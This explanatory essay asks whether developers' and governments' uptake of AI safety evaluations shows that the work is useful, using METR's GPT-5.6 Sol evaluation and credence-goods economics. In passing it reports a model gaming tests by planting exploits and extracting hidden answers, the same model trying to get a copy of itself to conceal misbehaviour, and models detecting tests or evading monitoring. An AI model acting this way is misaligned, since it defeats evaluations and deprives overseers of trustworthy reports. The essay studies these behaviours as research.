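# Does adoption by AI developers and governments tell a safety organization that its work is useful?

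## Who safety organizations work for and who uses their work

AI safety organizations are bodies outside the AI companies that try to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They do research, test models, build tools and write methods for others to follow. Much of their work concerns frontier developers, or labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most safety organizations rely on donations and sell nothing. A business learns whether its product is good from its customers, who complain or stop buying if they dislike it. Safety organizations have few such customers, so some founders and funders look instead at uptake, meaning whether developers and governments use an organization's evaluations, tools, methods or findings.

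Most of the evidence on uptake comes from third-party evaluators, which are organizations outside a developer that test or review its models or practices. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research is a company whose main subject, according to its *About Apollo*, is scheming, which means AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. It tests models for the major labs, advises governments and is building a tool to monitor AI agents. SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit that measures how much a model could help someone misuse biology. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models to inform governments about what the models can do. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, an investor-backed company, make tools for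 looking into models. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

Evaluators test a model in several ways. They ask it long lists of questions and grade the answers automatically, set it tasks to carry out on a computer, and have experts probe it. They also run studies comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who use ordinary tools such as internet search. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute took its present name in February 2025, estimated that the quickest round of automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and the most thorough takes several weeks. The institute also warned that the science was too young for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

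### One evaluation, from access to publication

METR and OpenAI both published accounts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer of 2026. OpenAI gave METR access under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2026). METR could send requests to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, which has no content filters and does not refuse requests. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the notes the model writes before it answers. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to running the model in its coding software. Within METR, only the researchers directly involved learn about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, *How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

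METR then began testing the model on its standard set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours.

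The measurement went wrong because the model cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model scores better by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run on the same test software, but added that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

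The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR's usual rule treats such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR concluded that none of these numbers was a robust measurement.

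METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for tying safeguards to what its models can do. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it. The reassuring conclusion therefore relied on the developer's own evidence, although METR had found the cheating through its own tests.

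OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found this somewhat reassuring because a company that catches and reports such open misconduct would probably catch worse. But it added that a future model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection, and that testing a model shortly before release can't rule this out. Checking would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which is why embedded assessments give outsiders access similar to an employee's.

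OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's text before publication. Both organizations informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR reports that it did not change any conclusions or its tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

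The post appeared on June 26, 2026, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited group of organizations. On July 9, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document reporting the model's tests and safeguards. It contains one paragraph on METR's work, written by OpenAI. OpenAI included the main finding, with the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the time horizon was unreliable, but left out the three estimates. It also added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI placed the model below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, which is lower than the "Critical" threshold METR had addressed. METR's verdict was therefore consistent with OpenAI's classification but not enough to establish it.

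### Payer, user, judge and beneficiary

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, different people paid for the work, used it, judged its quality, and were supposed to benefit from it. At a restaurant, a customer who buys her own lunch fills all four roles. The cook can therefore learn something about the food from whether she comes back, at least if she had other places to go.

METR gets most of its income from donors and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Its listed supporters include foundations such as the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, individual givers, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no fee for evaluations. Developers do contribute free access to their models and free tokens, the units in which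 they meter use, and METR uses these for research as well as for evaluations.

A donor to METR does not use what her money buys, and she hears about it mainly from METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) includes the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in a list of further publications, in the same item as METR's reviews of companies' own risk assessments. The next item is evaluation software that METR had released for others, "including at least one government unit". A careful donor can read the evaluation itself, but she has no decision to make about a model that would depend on it, so she has no direct experience of whether it helped.

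OpenAI was the most visible user of the result, which it put in its system card. METR says it also wants to inform governments and the public, and anyone can read its post. OpenAI paid no fee, but it spent staff time, did some legal review and risked an embarrassing finding.

It is harder to say who judged the quality of the work. METR did so in part when it declared its own measurement unreliable. OpenAI knew the model and the incidents well enough to check the rest, but it had a product to launch. Outsiders can examine METR's reasoning and published methods, but not the confidential material behind them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) notes that public information rarely lets a reader work out the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce,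 who have a stake in more outside auditing but also have first-hand experience of it.

The intended beneficiary of the work is mostly the public, who did not order the evaluation and cannot reject it. If METR had missed a dangerous ability, the public would have borne much of the harm and might never have learned that an evaluator could have detected that ability.

Other organizations are funded differently. Apollo Research changed from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and raised money from investors to build products, while philanthropists still support its governance work and some of its research (Apollo Research, 2026). SecureBio reported in its *2025 in Review* that it had a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, grants from the Frontier Model Forum (the developers' industry association), and income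 from licensing its evaluations to labs. Some of SecureBio's users therefore also pay for its work.

That restores some of the information a customer's choices give about usefulness, but it also tempts the organization to please the customer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows no sign that SecureBio gave in to that temptation. The report describes the organization's purpose as helping developers understand and reduce risk, and it thanks OpenAI for the opportunity. It also says that the model, with its safeguards on, refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. A captured evaluator would be tempted to leave that result out, though one unflattering result doesn't establish how an evaluator behaves over years of working with the same few clients.

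### The missing signal and the proposed substitute

A startup that makes something nobody wants quickly runs out of money. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, a founder who went through the startup program Y Combinator recalls that the company's first idea failed, and that three weeks later the team was working on a new one that brought in revenue. A donor-funded research group can be just as wrong about what the world needs without losing its funding. Its researchers may publish and its donors may renew their grants for several years before anyone asks whether the research question was worth answering.

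"Revenue is a reality check," write Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes in *AI safety needs startups*, an essay for BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. They argue that a research group can survive for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis, without ever proving its value to people who would use the work. They say unused research fails silently, whereas everyone can see when a company fails. Both writers have a stake in the conclusion, since Mawby is building a safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, which encourages people to found them. They name no research group that spent years on the wrong problem, so the essay explains how this could happen but not how often it does. They also concede that markets price safety badly and that some startups with a sound safety idea will drift towards whatever grows fastest.

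Selling their work can't solve this problem for all safety organizations, because some safety work has no buyer. The public would benefit from an early warning about a dangerous model, but no member of the public will commission one, and the developer may prefer not to hear it. Grantmakers exist partly to pay for this kind of work. They can impose some discipline by turning down weak proposals, but they usually judge a plan or a report, and only rarely the experience of using the result.

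The proposed remedy is therefore to keep the donations and watch who adopts the work. A developer's safety team or a government institute has its own problems to solve and limited time, so if it adopts an evaluation or a tool and keeps using it, the organization may learn roughly what it would have learned from a paying customer. Safety organizations already point to adoption and demand when they describe themselves. METR tells prospective staff in *Careers* that companies, government bodies and the broader public have widely used its research, and that most major AI developers have adopted the kind of safety policy it helped to propose. Apollo Research cited fast-growing demand for its research and evaluations as a reason for becoming a company.

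Adopters may choose what suits them. When a developer takes up an evaluator's work, its own product is being inspected, and it can favor an inspector who is quick, discreet and easy to work with. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, and they want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop around for a favorable auditor. Evaluators have limited means of going ahead without the developer. Of the fifteen evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve were partnerships with the company concerned. The other three had no company involvement, and all dealt with Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download.

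OpenAI's use of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol can be read as a hopeful sign or a worrying one. The company let outsiders test its flagship model and told them about embarrassing incidents, and its system card repeated their finding about cheating. But OpenAI also decided what they could see, had the right to block some of their conclusions, and received a verdict that gave it no reason to delay the launch. The fact that OpenAI used the evaluation therefore doesn't show whether the evaluation made the public any safer.

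## What a customer's choice tells a supplier

Even an ordinary sale doesn't always show that the product did any good. People go back to mechanics who overcharge them, and some buy vitamins they don't need. Economists have studied when a purchase is evidence of quality, and much of what they found also applies to a developer that uses an evaluation without buying it.

A customer signal is what a supplier learns about its product from people choosing it, paying for it, complaining about it or abandoning it. The supplier sees what people do and wants to infer how good the product is for them. It can do so only if people act differently when the product is good than when it is bad. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

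odds of "good" after the choice = odds before × P(choice if good) ÷ P(choice if bad)

Suppose a cook thinks her new dish is as likely to be good as bad. She believes that 60% of guests would order it again if it were good, and 20% if it were bad. One repeat order triples the odds that the dish is good, so she should be 75% confident in it. If 60% of guests would order it again either way, she should still be only 50% confident after a thousand repeat orders.

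### When quality affects the choice

The ratio differs from one only if quality affects what the customer does. That is most likely when she receives the benefit herself. An assistant who orders lunch for a meeting may never taste the food, so her next order depends on what she happens to hear about it.

The customer also has to be able to judge the product. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of something a buyer can inspect beforehand, and wine as something she has to try. Her first order of a wine mostly reflects what the label or a friend led her to expect, so a second order is better evidence of the wine's quality.

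A customer's choice is better evidence of value when she gives up something for it, whether money, time or the chance to have something else. A guest who pays $30 for a meal presumably expects it to be worth at least that much to her. If the meal is free, she will accept anything better than her alternatives, so good and mediocre cooks may both fill their tables. Refusing a free meal is more informative than accepting one, because few people turn down a free meal they expect to enjoy.

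A customer's choice is evidence that she values a product only if she can also refuse it or leave without penalty. Prisoners eat prison food every day, but this isn't evidence that they like it, because they have little choice.

A restaurant meal meets all four conditions fairly well. The guest eats the food, tastes it, pays for it and can go elsewhere next week, so the restaurant gets fast feedback on flavor. But it gets hardly any on what years of such meals will do to her heart, because she can't taste that.

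### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that an unhappy customer can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. When a customer leaves, the supplier loses money and has to guess what went wrong. Complaining takes more effort than leaving, but a complaint usually comes with a reason.

Hirschman's best-known case is the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly although its customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who minded most had switched to trucks, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Its managers could also count on public money to cover lost revenue, so losing customers did little to make them improve. Hirschman also noted that when all suppliers share a fault, customers may keep switching from one to another. Each supplier then gains about as many customers as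 it loses, so none has much reason to fix the fault.

A grant-funded safety organization loses no revenue when a developer stops using its evaluations, so it will notice only if its staff or donors are paying attention. It therefore depends more on users explaining their choices than a supplier with paying customers does.

Some customers tell a supplier which parts of its work they used. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company changed its testing procedure in response to their feedback, and published a list of the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. METR was one of the assessors, and its *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) also points readers to that list. An assessor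 can learn more about whether its work was useful from such a list than from being invited back.

### A car repair

A car owner receives the benefit of a repair, pays for it and can usually take the car elsewhere, but she can't easily judge what she bought. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence" for qualities that a buyer finds hard to judge even after the purchase. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well if the mechanic replaced the old ones too early as if the old ones were faulty, so the owner is satisfied in both cases.

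*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows how the type of fraud depends on what the customer can check. Suppose a customer pays only if her car runs, but can't see what the garage did. A dishonest garage will make a small repair and charge for a big one. Now suppose she asks for the replaced parts. The garage can no longer bill her for work it didn't do, but if the bigger job is more profitable, it will be tempted to replace a part that had nothing wrong with it.

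There is some evidence that this happens. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other patients in ways besides medical knowledge, so the gap is only suggestive. Evidence on garages is more direct. In a field experiment cited by Chiu and Karni (2020) in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Schneider (2012) found that garages recommended unnecessary repairs and missed necessary ones.

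Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem. Chiu and Karni model two garages that charge the same hourly price, with customers who can get a second opinion at some cost to themselves. They prove that no equilibrium is free of fraud, although their model leaves out reputation, which might restrain a garage that wants to be around in ten years. Dulleck and Kerschbamer are more hopeful. In their model, garages have reason to set prices that make honesty pay, provided that three assumptions hold:

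- Customers are alike.
- It is much cheaper to have one garage do both the diagnosis and the repair, so customers stay once they have a diagnosis.
- Customers can verify which repair the garage made, or the law holds the garage liable for an inadequate one.

If customers can check which repair was done, for example, a garage that earns the same profit on small and big jobs has no reason to recommend the wrong one. The way it sets its prices keeps it honest, but customers still can't tell whether they needed the repair.

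### Food that a donor pays for

In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann considered a buyer in an even worse position, a donor who gives an agency money to feed hungry people abroad. She can stop giving whenever she likes, but she doesn't eat the food and will probably never learn whether it arrived. The recipients know whether it arrived and whether it was any good, but they didn't pay for it and may have nothing else to eat. So neither the donor's next gift nor the length of the food queue is good evidence that the agency chose the right food.

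Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases in which buyers can't hold a seller to an ordinary contract because they can't check whether they got what they paid for. He argued that nonprofits arise partly in response. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who control it, so its managers gain less by delivering less than donors paid for, and donors have more reason to trust them.

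Hansmann (1981) himself stressed that contract failure is much weaker where nonprofits mainly charge customers for services than where they rely on donations. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that the theory applies only to donors, since nonprofits that serve customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the theory's claim about trust, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than businesses.

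Even if Hansmann was right, the ban on distributing profits protects donors mainly against greed. An honest agency can still ship rice to people who needed seed. Most donors to AI safety face the same problem, because a nonprofit evaluator can spend their money honestly and still measure the wrong thing. Recipients of food aid at least know whether they are still hungry. The public is worse placed, because nobody can notice a disaster that an evaluation helped to prevent.

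### A developer that accepts a free evaluation

Suppose a nonprofit offers to test a developer's new model without charge, and the developer accepts. The four conditions hold to different degrees.

A developer receives some of the benefit of a safety organization's work. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025, and some led to fixes in OpenAI's products. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessors can test a developer's safety claims by different methods and add to the developer's own capacity.

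A developer can also gain credibility from being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues argue that careful developers currently spend more on safety while careless ones can make similar claims cheaply, and that audits would help investors, business customers and insurers tell them apart. But outsiders may give a developer credit just for being evaluated, especially if they can't tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one.

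The public gets most of the benefit when risk is reduced. Developers benefit too, since a serious accident could set back the whole industry, as Brundage and colleagues say Three Mile Island set back nuclear power. But developers would bear only part of the damage from such an accident.

A customer such as OpenAI can judge the problems that an evaluator finds, because its engineers can reproduce a reported vulnerability and see whether it is real. The company also knows a good deal about test design. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) advises others on how to assess frontier models validly.

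A clean result is much harder to judge. The evaluator may have found nothing because the model is safe or because the tests were weak, and the developer's later experience will often be the same in both cases. If the danger is rare, even months of uneventful use won't show which explanation is right. A clean evaluation is therefore a credence good, like the brake shoes.

Unlike garages, most evaluators diagnose problems without selling the repair, which removes a motive for inventing faults. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies for a similar reason, so that doctors don't profit from the drugs they prescribe. But evaluators can still be tempted to overlook faults that the developer would rather not hear about.

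The developer gives something up even though it pays no money in this case. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Even a free evaluation takes staff time, and the developer may have to hand over unreleased models and proprietary information. METR sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality to reduce the risk of leaks.

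Outside testing can also go wrong. OpenAI has said that a mistake in setting up an outside test environment gave its models access to the public internet. A developer that accepts testing despite these drawbacks must expect to benefit from it.

The burden an evaluation places on a developer depends mostly on how much access the evaluator needs. A shallow test with a few standard questions asks almost nothing of the developer, so accepting it is weak evidence that the test is good. If a developer accepts a test that takes weeks and requires internal documents, that is stronger evidence that it wants what the evaluator offers, whether that is information or a good reputation.

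**Can it refuse or leave?** This condition comes closest to holding. An evaluator such as METR can't force a developer to take part. METR also let companies in its early 2026 pilot study drop out without publicity, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls a "silent exit option". A company that stays anyway gives METR some evidence that the company finds the exercise worthwhile. The public learns less, because outsiders see who took part but not who dropped out.

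The evaluator may be less free to leave than the developer. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced its option to leave and how readily it pushed back on redactions. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, also counts the free model access it gets from labs among METR's conflicting incentives. An evaluator that falls out with a leading developer may lose a large part of what it wants to study. METR lists five companies as past partners in piloting risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

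The small number of developers also limits what an evaluator can learn by counting those that adopt its work. Three guests who independently reorder the cook's dish raise the odds in its favor 27-fold, but if the second and third order it only because the first did, their orders add no evidence. Likewise, a developer that accepts an evaluation because its rivals have done so adds little evidence that the evaluation is useful.

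### Usability, demand and effect

An evaluator can get excellent feedback on some questions and none on others. Feedback on usability shows whether people can work with the product. For an evaluation, that includes whether the software runs on the developer's systems and whether the developer's engineers understand the results. Feedback on demand shows whether customers want the product enough to give something up for it and ask for it again. Feedback on effect would show whether the product left the people it is meant to benefit better off than they would have been without it.

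Customers can keep choosing a product that doesn't do them the good it was meant to, even when everyone is honest. Families may find a food parcel easy to cook and queue for the next one. To learn whether the parcel improved their children's nutrition, someone would have to compare those children with similar ones who received something else or nothing.

The AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI gave the institute plenty of feedback on usability and demand. From May to August 2025 the two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so that the institute could test better. The fixes that followed are also relevant to the work's effect, because repairing a vulnerability changes the product. But OpenAI might have found the same vulnerabilities itself a month later, and attackers might have found others that were just as useful. To estimate the effect, the institute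 would need to know how likely each of these was, and OpenAI's gratitude and further invitations wouldn't help much with that.

OpenAI's published responses to the review of gpt-oss show that the assessors' advice was clear enough to act on and that the company took some of it. They don't show how much more accurate the revised procedure was, or whether a different estimate would have changed the decision to release the model.

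Researchers who study garages get around the customer's ignorance by taking in a car whose faults they already know and comparing the mechanic's diagnosis with those faults. A developer could likewise plant a hazard in a model and give the model to several evaluators without telling them what to look for. The evaluators would learn how often they miss something dangerous, which satisfied users can't tell them. They would still have to find out what the developer does with a warning.

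## The argument that uptake supplies the missing feedback

People who want safety organizations to track their uptake can accept that a developer's choice is weak evidence. They only need to show that it is better than what a donor-funded organization has now. Their case has four premises:

1. Donor-funded research gets slow, indirect correction.
2. Users know about practical needs that researchers miss.
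3. An evaluation or tool that nobody uses reduces no risk.
4. What users want correlates with what reduces risk.

If all four hold, uptake is evidence that a piece of work is valuable, and its users are good people to ask how to improve it. The argument comes mainly from people who want more safety organizations to become businesses, so they usually talk about revenue. A developer that uses an evaluation for free may supply some of the same information as a paying customer.

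### Donors are slow to correct mistakes

In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol and a co-author compare how quickly nonprofits and businesses find out that they are going wrong. A nonprofit goes back to its donors every 3 to 12 months, while a business can see within days, or even seconds, whether people are buying. Customers also know what they want, whereas grantmakers often have to work out what future people would want.

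Their example is their own donation platform, Manifund, a nonprofit that covers most of its costs by charging a 5% fee on donations. They could ask donors for money instead, but they prefer the fee because Manifund would close if people stopped finding it helpful and left. In the comments, a Manifund colleague adds that two funders sometimes each wait for the other to support a project, which can take weeks or months to sort out. An applicant learns nothing about the quality of her project from such a delay.

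Researchers can correct some mistakes without customers, though. In March 2026 METR fixed an error in how it calculates time horizons. For each AI model, METR fits a curve that links the model's chance of completing a task to *t*, the time a human would need for it:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the values that best fit the model's results, but its calculation also penalized steep curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this inflated the time horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

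METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR checked its tasks and changed or removed some because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could easily cheat on them. A developer could have quoted METR's earlier numbers in its product announcements without noticing anything wrong.

But METR could keep checking its calculations without ever learning whether anyone needs to know a model's time horizon. The premise is therefore most convincing when applied to the choice of question. Colleagues and critics can catch a wrong answer, but nobody finds out that a careful answer is useless until someone tries to use it.

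A grantmaker at the philanthropic organization Longview replied to Carol that a coming abundance of funding could make this the easiest time yet to found an ambitious nonprofit. Carol doubted that more money would make grantmaking much faster, because she suspected that funders hold back mainly for fear of supporting harmful or low-quality projects. Even if grants came faster, the grantmakers approving them still wouldn't have used the work.

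### What users know

Developers have written down some of what they want from outside testers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Forum's member companies use assessors to check the companies' own tests, test independently, and provide extra expertise. The companies want assessors who use rigorous methods, know the relevant field, and give recommendations the company can act on. They also want assessors to work with only the information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they receive it. A member of the public might also want assessors to be free to publish unfavorable findings.

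OpenAI's requests are more technical and show that a developer can know things an outsider may not. A model carries out long tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after an error. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant information as the record of the task grows. An evaluator who left out compaction would underestimate what the model could do. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its coding software.

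The amount of computing an evaluator uses also affects the result. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in one hacking evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI wants evaluators to describe a result like this as a lower bound.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether a model cheated, refused to answer, had already seen the questions, faced a broken task or underperformed on purpose. Its example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which human reviewers found that some apparent successes were cheating. Accounting for the cheating cut the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Following OpenAI's advice can therefore raise or lower a capability estimate, which suggests that OpenAI wants accurate measurements as well as reassuring ones.

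People outside the companies also notice gaps. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR didn't test models in Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, although much of the practical progress in 2025 came from such coding programs. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both. The critic was wrong, but METR could still learn that at least one attentive reader didn't know what it had tested.

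Sometimes the evaluator already knows about the gap. METR (2026) acknowledged that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. A user's complaint about this might make the gap more urgent, but wouldn't tell METR anything new.

In at least one documented case, an evaluator improved its method while working with a developer. During its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI review the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR also gave OpenAI a new "assurance checklist", and *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it again relied on the model's reasoning and on OpenAI's statements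 about how it had trained the model and what it expected the model to do.

This supports the premise only in part. METR improved its method because OpenAI gave it access and answered its questions, which isn't the same as a dissatisfied user telling METR what was wrong. The new method also makes METR depend more on what the developer chooses to tell it.

Complaints and requests had a more direct effect on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running evaluations. Here the government body supplied the tool and a safety organization, Apollo Research, used it. Apollo's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial in which Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and built many of the features Apollo requested by the next morning.

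Apollo had hesitated to switch to Inspect because moving its evaluations would take weeks and it would lose control over the software's design. It switched anyway, giving up its own software when it could have kept using it. Its decision therefore gave Inspect's developers much stronger evidence that their software was useful than a download would have.

METR also moved from its own software to Inspect, whose creator told the UK AISI that he had accepted contributions from hundreds of users. A related library contains more than 90 ready-made evaluations, and its users include the British and American government institutes. The library's maintainers adjust the evaluations in response to feedback, according to Manifund's *Inspect Evals*.

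Software is an easy case because an engineer can tell within a day whether a new feature works. Users are less reliable at finding faults in test questions, even questions they have paid for. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability made by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns these questions and can see the solutions to all but 50.

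OpenAI was a paying customer with good reason to look for mistakes, since a wrong answer key would lower its models' scores. That wasn't enough to get the mistakes fixed before June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 135 problems across the whole test and removed another 12 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

### Work that nobody uses

Suppose a safety organization can build one of two tools. The first would prevent 20 serious accidents if developers used it, but has a 5% chance of adoption. The second would prevent 2 and has an 80% chance of adoption. On average, the first tool prevents 1 accident and the second prevents 1.6, so an organization that ignored adoption would build the less useful tool.

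The best reason to care about uptake, even when it is weak evidence of quality, is that a good test for dangerous autonomy can't help a developer that never runs it. Learning how to work with developers is therefore part of a safety organization's job. But uptake is not enough, because developers may adopt a test that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The people who made it would then think they were making progress when they weren't.

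Work can also reduce risk without any developer adopting it. Suppose the research behind the first tool would also persuade a legislature to pass a law that prevents one accident, whether or not developers use the tool. Developing the first tool would then prevent 2 accidents on average and be the better choice.

Safety organizations do pursue this route. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* presents its proposal as a way to better inform the public, and METR has tested Chinese models without their developers' involvement. According to Apollo Research, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate in September 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. He proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. If Congress took those steps, it could bind developers that had never invited Apollo to test their models.

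Laws and public pressure still depend on somebody using the work, whether legislators, journalists or voters. The premise is therefore true only if "nobody" means nobody at all, rather than no developer. An organization that counts only use by developers will undervalue work meant for everyone else.

An organization that relies on uptake may also give up on work too early. A theory that no one uses this year may be useless, or an engineer may need it in ten years, and uptake looks the same in both cases until then. Hobbhahn, who favors commercial safety work, thinks market feedback would harm most theoretical research and most work on AI governance. An organization with no obvious business case would have to change direction to find one.

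### What users want and what reduces risk

The last premise is the hardest to defend. Critics of for-profit safety organizations reply that customers give feedback about their immediate problems, not about AI safety. A company that listens to its customers will get better at making what they buy, whether or not that makes a catastrophe less likely.

Hobbhahn answers this objection in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). By artificial general intelligence (AGI), he means systems that can do research projects an expert would need six months or longer to finish. He expects these systems to resemble today's, so tools that work now should be adaptable to them. He also argues that some everyday problems overlap with the dangerous ones. For example, companies already pay for access controls to stop malicious employees, and the same controls could limit a misaligned AI.

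He admits that almost everything depends on this transfer. If what a company learns from its customers doesn't carry over to future systems, he thinks selling products is a distraction at best. By his own account, anyone who believes safety depends mostly on new theory should reject his argument.

Hobbhahn also describes how a company might get "pulled sideways". It might start by selling safety evaluations to labs, then find that they pay more for capability tests and environments for training models. Or there might be too few labs to support it, so it turns to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with advanced AI. He worries about motivated reasoning, since a founder can always argue that the extra revenue will help safety later.

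Developers' requests sometimes match what safety requires and sometimes conflict with it. They match when OpenAI asks evaluators to use a strong harness, because the evaluators are then less likely to miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI has also let some evaluators read its models' reasoning, so they can see signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Both practices give OpenAI better warning of danger.

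Access is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum's members want assessors to receive only the information they need, partly to protect trade secrets. But METR would need deep internal access to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring. Apollo Research also argues that evaluators need deeper access to models' workings because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. An evaluator that asked for less access to please its users could become easier to work with but worse at finding these dangers.

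### A product for sale and an invitation to test

Apollo Research can compare two kinds of users because it evaluates models for developers and also sells a product. It became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, citing growing demand and the need for safety research and tools to operate on a much larger scale, which it thought would be easier as a company. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

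Apollo put its products in a separate part of the company. It also reserved two board seats, the third and a future sixth, for directors independent of the company and its funders. These directors may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, so the other two directors could outvote the one in the reserved seat.

Companies use the product, Watcher, to monitor AI agents that write code, and it can block an action before the agent carries it out. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* gives deleted code and leaked data as examples of what it prevents. A company can install a free version or arrange a business contract. By late 2026 Watcher was checking trillions of tokens a month for growing software firms and multinational companies.

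A Watcher customer meets the conditions for an informative choice much better than a developer that accepts a free evaluation. She has her own code to protect, can try the product before paying and can stop using it if it gets in the way. Apollo needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, but it doesn't need hers to offer Watcher. She also has little reason to want Watcher to overlook a failure, since she would have to clean up afterwards, whereas a developer about to launch a model may have mixed feelings about what an evaluator finds.

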